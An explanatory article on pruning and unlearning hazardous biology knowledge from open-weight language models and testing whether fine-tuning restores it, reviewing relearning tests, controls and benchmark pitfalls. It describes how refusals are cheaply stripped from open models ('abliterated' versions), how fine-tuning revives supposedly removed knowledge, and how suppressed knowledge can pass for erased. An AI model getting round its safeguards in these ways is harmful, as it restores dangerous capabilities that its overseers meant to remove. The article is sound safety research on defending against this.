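# Pruning Biology Knowledge from a Model's Weights, and Whether Fine-Tuning Brings It Back

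## What it means to remove biology knowledge from a model's weights

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. What the model can do with French, tax law or virology depends on their final values. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file so that anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and change it.

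Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer apply most of their usual safety measures. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and those with closed models can also watch for misuse and ban accounts. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US policy research organisation, said in an interview published by RAND that developers "can no longer enforce safety controls" after release. Her team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of the leading closed systems, and that stripping out their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra gave no price and named no models, so others cannot check her summary, but the practice is common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated", the label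 for models altered to stop refusing, returns more than 8,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Guerra also said that getting information out of a model is only a small part of carrying out an attack, and that researchers may never manage to build safeguards that withstand tampering. One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous knowledge before release, so that the model contains none even if someone disables its refusals. But anyone who downloads the model can also train it further. Removal is useful only if it makes it substantially harder to restore the knowledge that way, and testing this is surprisingly fiddly.

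### Where the knowledge sits, and ways to cut it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately, and it consists of many small units called neurons. In simplified form, its output for a vector $x$ is

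$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

Neuron $i$ compares $x$ with its input weights $w_i$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into an activation, which is large when the match is good and near zero when it is poor. The neuron multiplies its output weights $v_i$ by this activation and adds the result to the total. The simplest form of pruning sets $v_i$ to zero, so that the neuron contributes nothing for any text. Pruning also includes zeroing single weights and deleting larger components, such as a whole attention block.

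To prune biology, a developer has to find the parts of the model that matter for biology and for little else. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such parts exist. A neuron that responds to text about viral proteins may be just as active on text about vaccines, or on an unrelated pattern of grammar. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this overlap makes the side effects of a removal hard to predict. They also raise a problem that more precise pruning would not solve: much hazardous biology knowledge is also useful, and a model may be able to reconstruct a missing piece by combining harmless facts it still has.

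Pruning is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer supplies a forget set of text or questions covering the knowledge to remove, and a retain set on which the model should perform as well as before. Most unlearning methods delete nothing, but train the model further so that it performs worse on the forget set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), for instance, scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. Data filtering avoids the need for unlearning by leaving biology documents out of the training data.

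Fine-tuning is the operation that all of these have to withstand. It is ordinary training, continued on a smaller and more specific dataset. At each step the trainer measures the model's error on some examples, the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A zero that pruning has left behind is a number like any other, and further training may move it. Even if it stays at zero, the surviving neurons can change until they do the missing one's work.

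### Refusing to answer and not knowing

A model that declines a question about a pathogen may still contain the answer. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured what they call the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, in open Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. For biology they used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that researchers treat as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a post about the work from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that scores rose with size across Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It also reports that after the team removed the refusals, the models became more likely to answer dangerous questions and the larger ones kept their knowledge, which means refusal training had changed the models' responses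 but left the underlying knowledge largely intact.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how five small open models refuse biology prompts, starts from an argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of a reply. A model trained this way may comply if the prompt is simply reframed. A refusal is structurally different if it is accompanied by real suppression of the hazard-related features inside the network, but even that suppression doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. Unlearning has a similar problem, because it can leave a model that tries to answer and gets the answer wrong while the fact remains recoverable from the weights.

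### Three states that give the same score

Three models could all score 27% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25%, for different reasons. In the first, the knowledge is suppressed, meaning the weights still encode it but something stops it from reaching the output. The second learned the knowledge, but a removal method erased it. The third never learned it because its developer kept the biology out of the training data.

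Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of erasure. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Suppose that it had been 1949, and that the model had trained on text with that date instead. If unlearning has truly erased the fact, the final weights should come out no different in any predictable way. Write $Y$ for the correct answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning; erasure then means that the mutual information between them is zero,

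$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

so that even a perfect reader of the weights could do no better than guess. (The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.) No one can compute this quantity for a model with billions of parameters, so in practice researchers fall back on a relearning test: they fine-tune the model after the removal and watch how much comes back, and how fast.

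Fine-tuning on enough biology text will teach biology to any competent model, whether or not it knew any before. A relearning test is therefore hard to interpret without a never-trained control, which is a similar model that never saw the forget data and gets exactly the same fine-tuning. The figures below are invented.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | After a little fine-tuning | After a lot |
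|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge suppressed | 27% | 60% | 65% |
| Knowledge erased | 27% | 34% | 64% |
| Never trained on biology | 27% | 34% | 64% |

Only the middle column of scores distinguishes the suppressed model from the others. It recovers to 60% with an amount of training that brings the control only to 34%. The erased model matches the control in every column, which is the result a developer who wants erasure should hope for. If the removal had been partial, the model's row would fall between those of the suppressed model and the control.

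Real results can also fall outside this range. In a small experiment in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained BERT-Tiny, a very small text model, to 91.7% accuracy on a target task, then removed the skill until accuracy fell to about 53%, close to chance. The resulting model needed 252 fine-tuning steps on average to recover. A copy that had never trained on the task needed 75 steps, and a network with random weights had not reached the same point after 1,000.

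The scrubbed model took longer to relearn the skill than the control, but no model can have less of a skill than one that never trained on it. The extra delay must therefore come from some other effect of scrubbing on the weights, and the 252 steps are not evidence of a thorough removal. The averages cover only three runs of a tiny model, and the two models were not perfectly matched, since the control did worse on the tasks that both should have kept. Rosati and colleagues also show that the speed of recovery depends on the fine-tuning set-up, and on ways of writing the weights that leave the model's outputs unchanged. Compared with the random network, a model that never saw the forget data has a large head start from its general training, and removing only biology would not take that away.

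Few studies include a control model that was never trained on the biology, because such a model is expensive to produce. If the original model learned the biology in pretraining, the long first phase of training on enormous amounts of text, a proper control requires repeating that phase without the biology. Deeb and Roger complain that studies of relearning speed usually have no reliable baseline, so nobody can tell whether relearning in a given number of training steps indicates hidden knowledge or fresh learning.

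### What the model trains on afterwards

How much a returning score proves depends on what was in the fine-tuning data.

The obvious test is to fine-tune the pruned model on the removed material itself. This corresponds to an attacker who already has the relevant papers and wants a model that has learned them. It directly measures how many training steps or tokens it takes to bring performance on the forget set back to a stated level. This test needs a control more than any other, because the fine-tuning data contain the answers.

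Deeb and Roger get around this by retraining the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and testing it only on the others. They choose facts that cannot be inferred from one another and split them at random. If the held-out facts come back, they must still have been in the weights, because the retraining could not have taught them. One of their datasets consists of invented people with random birth years. They also ran a never-trained control, which is easy to do with invented facts. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never been trained on these birth years, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%.

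Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. They taught it the birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half, where the knowledge had to be, and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays marked for forgetting fell to 35%. Retraining on some of those birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%. The test therefore detects suppression when suppression is certain, although Deeb and Roger doubt how far such an artificial case carries over to natural ones.

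The paper acknowledges gaps in the method. If a model hid each fact by a separate mechanism, uncovering some facts would not uncover the others, and the test would wrongly indicate that they had been erased. The test also requires knowledge that comes in independent pieces, such as birth years. The ability to plan an experiment can't be divided this way, and much of what worries people about biology is closer to that ability.

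Fine-tuning on unrelated data is the weakest of these attacks, so a removal that fails against it has failed badly. Text that has nothing to do with biology cannot teach biology, so any biology knowledge that returns was still in the weights. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another unlearning method, LLMU, and found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the earlier performance. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own paperwork might therefore undo the removal without noticing. Withstanding this attack is only weak evidence that a removal worked, since someone who wants the biology back will train on biology text.

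### What the scores measure

WMDP-Bio is convenient because a computer can mark it in minutes and so many experiments report it that their results can be roughly compared. It tests whether a model can pick the right answer from four options, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that it has become bad at this kind of question. Doshi and Stickland found that simple rephrasing, or showing the model five worked examples first, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than ten-fold. A rise of that size has to start below 10%. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so a score below 10% there would suggest that the model was failing to give usable answers more than that it lacked the knowledge.

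High scores can also be hard to interpret. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer informative about what new models can do, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Deeb and Roger had to filter the wider WMDP collection before using it because several questions drew on the same piece of information and others tested skills rather than knowledge.

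To check whether the removal damaged anything else, researchers usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across dozens of school and professional subjects. Because the overall score averages across subjects, it can hide serious damage to one of them. Suppose that biology makes up a twentieth of the questions and that a clumsy removal lowers the biology score by 30 points. The overall score drops by only 1.5 points, which is easy to overlook, even though the model is now of little use to a biology student. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the model can still write coherent paragraphs.

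Loss is a finer measure than either. For text it is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so it registers small shifts long before any answer flips from wrong to right. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time through it, as the first step at which expected loss on the attacker's data reaches a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

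$$\tau^{\epsilon}=\min\{t:\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}.$$

Most tokens in a biology paper do not convey biology facts, so loss on these papers can fall during fine-tuning even if the model regains hardly any hazardous knowledge. The model may have picked up the field's style and vocabulary, or fine-tuning may have repaired general damage from the removal. Studies that report both loss and question accuracy are therefore easier to trust than those that report only one.

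To compare removals across models with different starting scores, it helps to express recovery as the share of lost accuracy that fine-tuning regains:

$$\text{share regained}=\frac{\text{after fine-tuning}-\text{after removal}}{\text{original}-\text{after removal}}.$$

If a model scores 65% on WMDP-Bio before removal, 30% after removal and 58% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning recovered 28 of the 35 lost points, or 80%.

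Deeb and Roger calculate recovery differently, dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. By that measure, recovery was at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining, in cases where unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. If an unlearned model started at 30% and the original model scored 65% after retraining, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model reached about 57%, and the share regained would be about 78%. The two measures differ more when recovery is low. A model that stayed at 30% would have regained nothing but would still have a ratio of 46%.

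The share of lost accuracy that fine-tuning restores can mislead when pruning removed little. A model that fell only from 65% to 60% and climbed back to 64% has regained 80% of its loss, but those four points could easily be noise. The share also doesn't account for how well a control model with no earlier biology training does after the same fine-tuning. If the pruned model rises from 30% to 58% and the control reaches 56%, almost all of the pruned model's gain is new learning, and the removal worked about as well as it could. If the control reaches only 33%, the knowledge behind most of the 28-point gain was still in the weights when the developer released them.

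## Pruning neurons out of a finished model

A developer with a trained model and no budget for further training can still delete parts of it. Deleting a neuron is easy, but choosing the right ones requires scoring every neuron in the network. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) proposed a method that needs little compute, called selective pruning. They tested it on computer code rather than biology because coding is a powerful skill with excellent datasets and little risk in a research setting.

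### Scoring a neuron

Most feed-forward neurons are inactive on most text. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore take zero as a neuron's default activation and assume that departures from zero carry information. They run a dataset $D$ through the model, record the neuron's activation $z(d)$ at each token $d$, and summarise the record in one of four ways:

$$I_{\text{freq}}=\frac{\#\{d: z(d)>0\}}{\#D},\qquad I_{\text{abs}}=\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{d}|z(d)|,$$

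$$I_{\text{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{d}z(d)^2},\qquad I_{\text{std}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{d}\big(z(d)-\bar z\big)^2}.$$

The first is the share of tokens on which the activation is positive, and the second is the average size of the activation. The third squares the activations before averaging them, so large ones count for more. The fourth measures how much the activation varies around its mean $\bar z$. Suppose one neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four tokens, and another has 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both have an $I_{\text{abs}}$ of 1, but the first has an $I_{\text{std}}$ of about 1.7 and the second has an $I_{\text{std}}$ of zero. The second neuron's activation is the same on every token, so it provides no information about the text. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly used $I_{\text{abs}}$, which performed well most consistently across models.

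A neuron that is important for biology may be just as important for everything else, so the score is a ratio:

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and stops a neuron that barely activates on anything from getting an enormous score by accident.

Pochinkov and Schoots then prune in a loop. They score all the neurons, delete the 2% with the highest scores by zeroing their incoming and outgoing weights, and score the remaining neurons again in the damaged model. They rescore because networks often have backup parts, which do little until another part is removed and then may take over its function without any training. They ran all 50 rounds, until no neurons were left, to see the whole curve. A developer would stop once the general damage reached some limit.

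Rescoring made less difference than one might expect from this argument. In OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, deleting the same number of neurons in a single pass did slightly better at first, though the margin was close to statistical error. The single pass went wrong later, when the model's coding accuracy rose for several steps as more neurons were deleted.

The method has difficulty in a hypothetical case where the forget set is hazardous virology papers, the retain set is general text with a fair amount of ordinary medicine, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

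| Neuron | Importance on forget set | Importance on retain set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, active on virology | 0.90 | 0.05 | 15 |
| B, active on virology and ordinary medicine | 0.80 | 0.39 | 2 |
| C, active on a common pattern of grammar | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The developer prunes neuron A first, with almost no harm to the model's other abilities. Suppose that B then takes over some of A's function, raising B's importance on the forget set to 1.20. B's score is now 3, which makes it the next neuron to prune. Deleting B makes the model worse at ordinary medicine, but keeping it preserves whatever virology B supports. A better scoring formula would not help, because B supports both kinds of knowledge.

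The outcome also depends on what the developer put in the retain set. If the set had hardly any medical text, B's importance on it might be 0.07, which would give B a score of 10 from the start. The loop would delete B early, and a check on the retain set would show almost no damage, because the set has too little medical text to reveal it.

### What happened to the coding

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned several families of open models, using code from GitHub as the forget set. The retain set was the Pile, a large general text dataset, from which they had filtered most of the code. They measured accuracy as how often the model's top guess for the next token was correct.

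In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model in the study, pruning that cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When pruning stopped earlier, at a 5% loss on general text, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. The removal is clearly selective, but neither stopping point is good, because the first badly damages the model and the second leaves it with about two-thirds of its accuracy on code.

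Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, followed a similar pattern. It had risen 64-fold on code by the time it had doubled on general text.

The method also works on the attention part of each layer, where Pochinkov and Schoots treat each number that an attention head passes on as a neuron. To compare the two kinds of neuron, they subtracted the accuracy lost on general text from the accuracy lost on code and reported the largest difference over the 50 rounds.

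| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 points | 28.4 points |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 points | 41.7 points |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 points | 41.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 points | 46.6 points |

Pruning feed-forward neurons separated code from text much better than pruning attention neurons did in OPT, but no better in Pythia. Each difference comes from the pruning round that gave the best result, and it doesn't show how much general accuracy the model had lost by then.

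Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the contrast comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. The developers of OPT and Galactica used it in the feed-forward layers, and the developers of Pythia did not use it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite result, since a network trained with missing neurons might store everything redundantly. Their explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in training data and design, and the researchers did not train the same model with and without dropout. If the explanation is right, how well a developer can prune a model depends partly on a choice made before training.

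The choice of skill also mattered. In image classifiers, birds separated very well from everything else. Pochinkov and Schoots got worse separation when they tried to remove Python and keep other programming languages than when they removed code and kept ordinary text. This is expected, because Python shares loops, functions and brackets with many other languages.

A side experiment suggests that pruning is also risky when the two datasets are similar. To make LLaMA 2 less toxic, Pochinkov and Schoots compared its activations on toxic and civil news comments. One round of pruning removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. It reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero and lowered the model's MMLU score by 0.6 points. After a second round of the same size, MMLU fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the second round removed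 "critical neurons" that the whole model depends on. A ratio score should protect such neurons, because they should be about equally important on both datasets and so score near 1. But if the datasets are very similar, nearly every neuron will score near 1, and small differences may put a critical neuron at the top of the pruning list.

### From code to biology

Hazardous biology probably overlaps with the rest of biology more like Python overlaps with other code than like code overlaps with English. A paper on making a virus more transmissible shares most of its vocabulary, methods and background facts with a paper on a vaccine. If so, removing the hazardous part should damage the surrounding subject more than the headline figures for code suggest. This is an inference from coding experiments, because Pochinkov and Schoots did not test biology.

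They also note that the method needs a dataset that neatly captures the skill to remove. Code is easy to recognise, and a program can sort it by language. But whether a paragraph of virology is hazardous may depend on one detail, and neurons that respond to virology will be active either way.

In the follow-up *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied the same kind of pruning to many subjects in Mistral 7B, including biology. For each kind of text, they pruned feed-forward neurons until next-token accuracy on it fell by about 20%, then tested the model on individual MMLU subjects. Pruning for biology text reduced the college biology score to 75% of its original value and the high-school biology score to 85%, while accuracy on physics and chemistry text hardly changed. So pruning can locate biology knowledge in a general model, at least approximately.

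When Pochinkov and colleagues pruned a model for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, its score fell to 65% of the original in professional medicine and 70% in college biology, but only to 92% in virology. Pruning for the Enron corpus, a collection of corporate emails, lowered the virology score more, to 87%. Scores on single MMLU subjects are noisy (abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original score after pruning for code), so the comparison with emails may mean nothing. Even so, a developer who wanted a model that was bad at virology and good at medicine would have got roughly the reverse.

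The neurons themselves also overlapped in Mistral, where those that scored highest for PubMed Central, PubMed abstracts and grant descriptions from the US National Institutes of Health were often the same. *SIMU* (2025), an unlearning study outside biology, gives counts for the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B. A mask meant to cover only the forget set had 1,768 active neurons, like A in the invented example, while 14,968 "dual" neurons, like B, were also critical to the data the model was supposed to keep. Unlearning worked better when the researchers included the dual neurons than when they left them alone.

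### The test that Pochinkov and Schoots left out

Pochinkov and Schoots suppose that pruning is more likely to "eradicate" a behaviour than other ways of controlling a model, which may only hide it. This is partly right, since refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, while pruning deletes weights. However, the score picks out neurons that are active on a topic, but those neurons may not store any facts about it. If the deleted neurons mainly passed along information from elsewhere in the model, the facts are still there and the model needs only a new route to them.

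A relearning test would help to distinguish these cases, but the researchers did not run one. Their paper names a suitable measure, the anamnesis index, which is based on the number of training steps a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. They cited the expense of retraining large language models as their reason for not using it. They had run the pruning experiments on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The central claim in favour of pruning therefore remained a hypothesis in the paper that introduced the method.

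The paper's closest thing to a test of erasure is in image classification. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned an image model to forget the category "rocket". Its accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while its accuracy on the other categories fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. They then ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether particular images were in its training data. The attack identified 98.6% of the rocket images before pruning and 3.8% afterwards, compared with 3.2% for a model trained from scratch without rockets.

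That compares the pruned model with a never-trained control, and the two results were very close. For a second category, mushrooms, they were slightly further apart, at 2.8% against 0.7%. But the attack uses only the model's outputs, so a model that had suppressed its knowledge of rockets without losing it might also pass. Rockets are also easier to separate from the other 99 categories than branches of virology are from each other.

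Later work has pruned individual weights, which are much smaller units than neurons. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score each weight $W$ by its estimated effect on the loss:

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}.$$

To a first approximation, setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by $-I(W)$, so a weight with a large negative score on harmful responses helps to produce them. This score measures a weight's effect more directly than activation does, since a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. Orgad and colleagues zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful responses, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

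Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, was enough to sharply reduce compliance with harmful requests, even under attacks that normally defeat refusal training. General abilities stayed mostly intact. On its face, this separates harmful compliance from general abilities much better than anyone had managed by pruning neurons.

However, Orgad and colleagues separated a behaviour. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses. As a control, they used the same technique on factual knowledge and found it "not separable". Harmful responding was much easier to separate in models that had been through safety training than in the same models before it, which suggests that safety training had concentrated the behaviour in a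 few weights. Ordinary training doesn't concentrate facts about viruses in this way. Orgad and colleagues did not try to remove biology knowledge, and their control doesn't prove that no method could isolate facts, but it is evidence that more precise pruning won't be enough.

### Features instead of neurons

If neurons are the wrong unit because each one has several jobs, a natural response is to look for a better unit. Networks tend to represent concepts as combinations of many neurons, and they can fit in more concepts than they have neurons by letting the combinations overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo it. It takes the vector $x$ that passes through some layer of the language model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $f_1, f_2, \dots$, most of them zero or close to it, and then rebuilds the vector from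 the list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad x\approx b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding its input accurately and for using few non-zero numbers at a time. Each $f_i$ is the activation of one feature, and $d_i$ is that feature's direction in the model's vector space. Many features correspond to a topic that a person can name.

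Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used such features to try to remove biology from two of Google's small open Gemma models. Their main case study is feature 9163, about halfway through Gemma-2b-it, which is active on text about mutation, natural selection and adaptation. They chose a WMDP-Bio question on antibiotic resistance in bats that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99, and set the feature to various values whenever it became active.

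Setting the neuron to zero, which is equivalent to pruning it, made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of the correct answer began to fall, and at around −18 to −20 the model switched to a particular wrong answer, again with a probability above 0.99. Loss on general web text rose very little over this range.

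Farrell and colleagues don't establish why zeroing failed, but there are several plausible reasons. The feature marks a topic, and a model may not need that marker to retrieve the fact. Other features, or the same information at other tokens, may be enough for the right answer. A sparse autoencoder also captures only part of what is in the vector. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the real vectors in the second model, Gemma-2-2b-it, with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its loss on web text rose by 0.89, a large increase. Changing the autoencoder's features doesn't affect the information it misses.

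A negative value does something different from removal. Forcing feature $i$ to a value $c$ in effect changes the vector to

$$x'=x+(c-f_i)\,d_i .$$

If the feature's activation was 8, setting it to zero moves the vector by 8 units and removes that feature's contribution. Setting it to −20 moves the vector by 28 units, to a point the model would never reach by itself, since the feature's activation can't normally be negative. The model's behaviour on the bat question is consistent with this. It became certain of a wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the fact would be expected to guess, with its probability spread over the four options. When Farrell and colleagues shuffled the options, the model got 19 of the 24 possible orderings wrong. Guessing would get about 18 wrong, so this count alone doesn't rule it out.

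To test whether the biology direction itself mattered, they still used the biology features to decide when to intervene but pushed the vector in random directions. This worked much worse in Gemma-2-2b-it, so the direction contributed something there. It worked just as well in Gemma-2b-it, where the features may have served only to detect biology questions, after which any large push would spoil the answer.

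Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, extended the alarm idea in Gemma-2-2b. They found that feature activations are rarely exactly zero, so a rule that acts on any value above zero acts far too often, and they raised the threshold. In one version, when a biology feature exceeds the threshold, the method sets a different feature, which an automatic labeller had associated with refusal, to a large negative value. The table gives their best results for each method, with the unlearning method RMU for comparison.

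| Method | WMDP-Bio | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Forcing biology features negative | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Forcing the refusal feature negative | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The method with the lowest biology score leaves the biology features unchanged and uses them only as a trigger. It is hard to see this as removing biology from the model. The four MMLU subjects were history, geography, computer science and human aging, so the scores also don't measure how much ordinary biology the model lost. Farrell and colleagues used nearly the same four. In their comparison, forcing 10 to 20 features to negative values lowered WMDP-Bio scores about as much as RMU did, but hurt performance on these unrelated subjects more.

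The scores in the two studies are not comparable. Khoriaty and colleagues used all 1,273 questions. Farrell and colleagues used only those that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, to be more confident that it knew the answer. That left 172 questions for Gemma-2b-it and, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, 522 for Gemma-2-2b-it. (The original paper has an impossible 1,522 out of 1,273.)

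Even this strict filter let through questions that need little biology. Gemma-2b-it picked the right option in every ordering for 39 of the 172 questions without seeing the question text. Across the whole benchmark, the longest option is correct 42% of the time, and options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

A more basic problem for open-weight models is that neither study changed the weights. The intervention is extra code that runs alongside the model, and Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can easily remove it, so they consider the method suitable only for closed models. Farrell and colleagues suggest that future work might turn the intervention into a change to the weights, but pruning is probably not the way to do it. A deleted weight contributes nothing, so pruning is most like setting a feature to zero, which was the setting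 that had no effect on the bat question. One feature in one small model is weak evidence against pruning in general, but it shows that a component can be plainly about biology without being necessary for answering a biology question.

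## What happens when a pruned model is trained again

A relearning test on a small model takes very little compute. For *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) needed about an hour on one graphics card to fine-tune, prune and retrain a model, plus three and a half hours to rank its neurons. They pruned place names, not biology, and their models were tiny by current standards, but their study is an early example of the test that Pochinkov and Schoots left out.

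### Place names in three small models

Lo and colleagues used DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The paper gives GPT-2 1.5 billion parameters, which is the size of the largest version, but its results cover only 12 layers, which matches the smallest. The researchers first fine-tuned each model for three epochs, or passes through the training data, to find the names in news text and label each as a person, a place, an organisation or something else. They scored the models by F1,

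$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the model's labels that are right and the recall $R$ is the share of the real names that it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

To find the neurons for place names, the researchers ranked neurons by the gap between their average activation on words annotated as locations and their average on other words. They then set the weights of the half of all neurons with the largest gaps to zero and retrained the model on the labelling task. The table gives F1 for all kinds of name, averaged over three runs.

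| Model and neurons pruned | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained about 98% of its lost score in two epochs. A single run that pruned the neurons for people's names had a similar result.

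Recovery in two epochs is less alarming than it looks, because the general-purpose DistilBERT had learned the whole task in three and the retraining data contained the right labels. A copy that had never learned to label names might have done as well with the same training, but the paper doesn't include that control. Barez and colleagues cite the study among works showing that models relearn from only a few examples, but the dataset Lo and colleagues used has almost 15,000 English training sentences.

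The pruning was also not selective. In one DistilBERT run, F1 fell to 0.049 on place names and 0.028 on names of all kinds, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to label names. Some of the recovery must have come from repairing that general damage.

In DistilGPT2, pruning the supposed place-name neurons lowered F1 by only 0.049, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.224. If the ranking had found the neurons that the model relied on, pruning them should have caused the larger drop. Lo and colleagues treat the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that removing concept neurons triggers faster, more directed adaptation. However, the randomly pruned model had lost more than four times as much F1, so it had much more to recover.

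### Where the concept reappeared

After retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again to see which ones responded to place names. In DistilBERT, the concept had moved towards the middle of the network. The last of the six layers held 22% of the most responsive neurons before pruning and 9% after retraining, while the share in layer 4 rose from 14% to 20%. These figures account for the different numbers of neurons that pruning removed from each layer.

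The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In GPT-2, the responsive neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers. For DistilGPT2, the paper gives two sets of figures with different starting points. In the first, the last layer held 26% of the responsive neurons before pruning and 8% after retraining. In the second, which comes from the comparison with random pruning, the last layer held 7% before any pruning. So the shift that the paper attributes to pruning in the first set may be no larger than the difference between two unpruned copies.

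Lo and colleagues also looked at individual neurons. Neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT, originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". Two epochs into retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs "Bronze" was back among them, so the neuron had gained a new role while keeping part of its original one.

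They suggest that such neurons were "primed", meaning that they relearned the pruned concept because they already responded to something similar. To measure this, they compared the average meaning of a neuron's top words before and after, on a scale from −1 to 1, and treated scores above 0.5 as meaningful. Most neurons that had strongly relearned place names scored above 0.5. But when they pruned people's names, the average score across all neurons was about 0.2 or lower in each of the last three layers. They warn against drawing a definite link.

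### What gradient descent can do with a zeroed neuron

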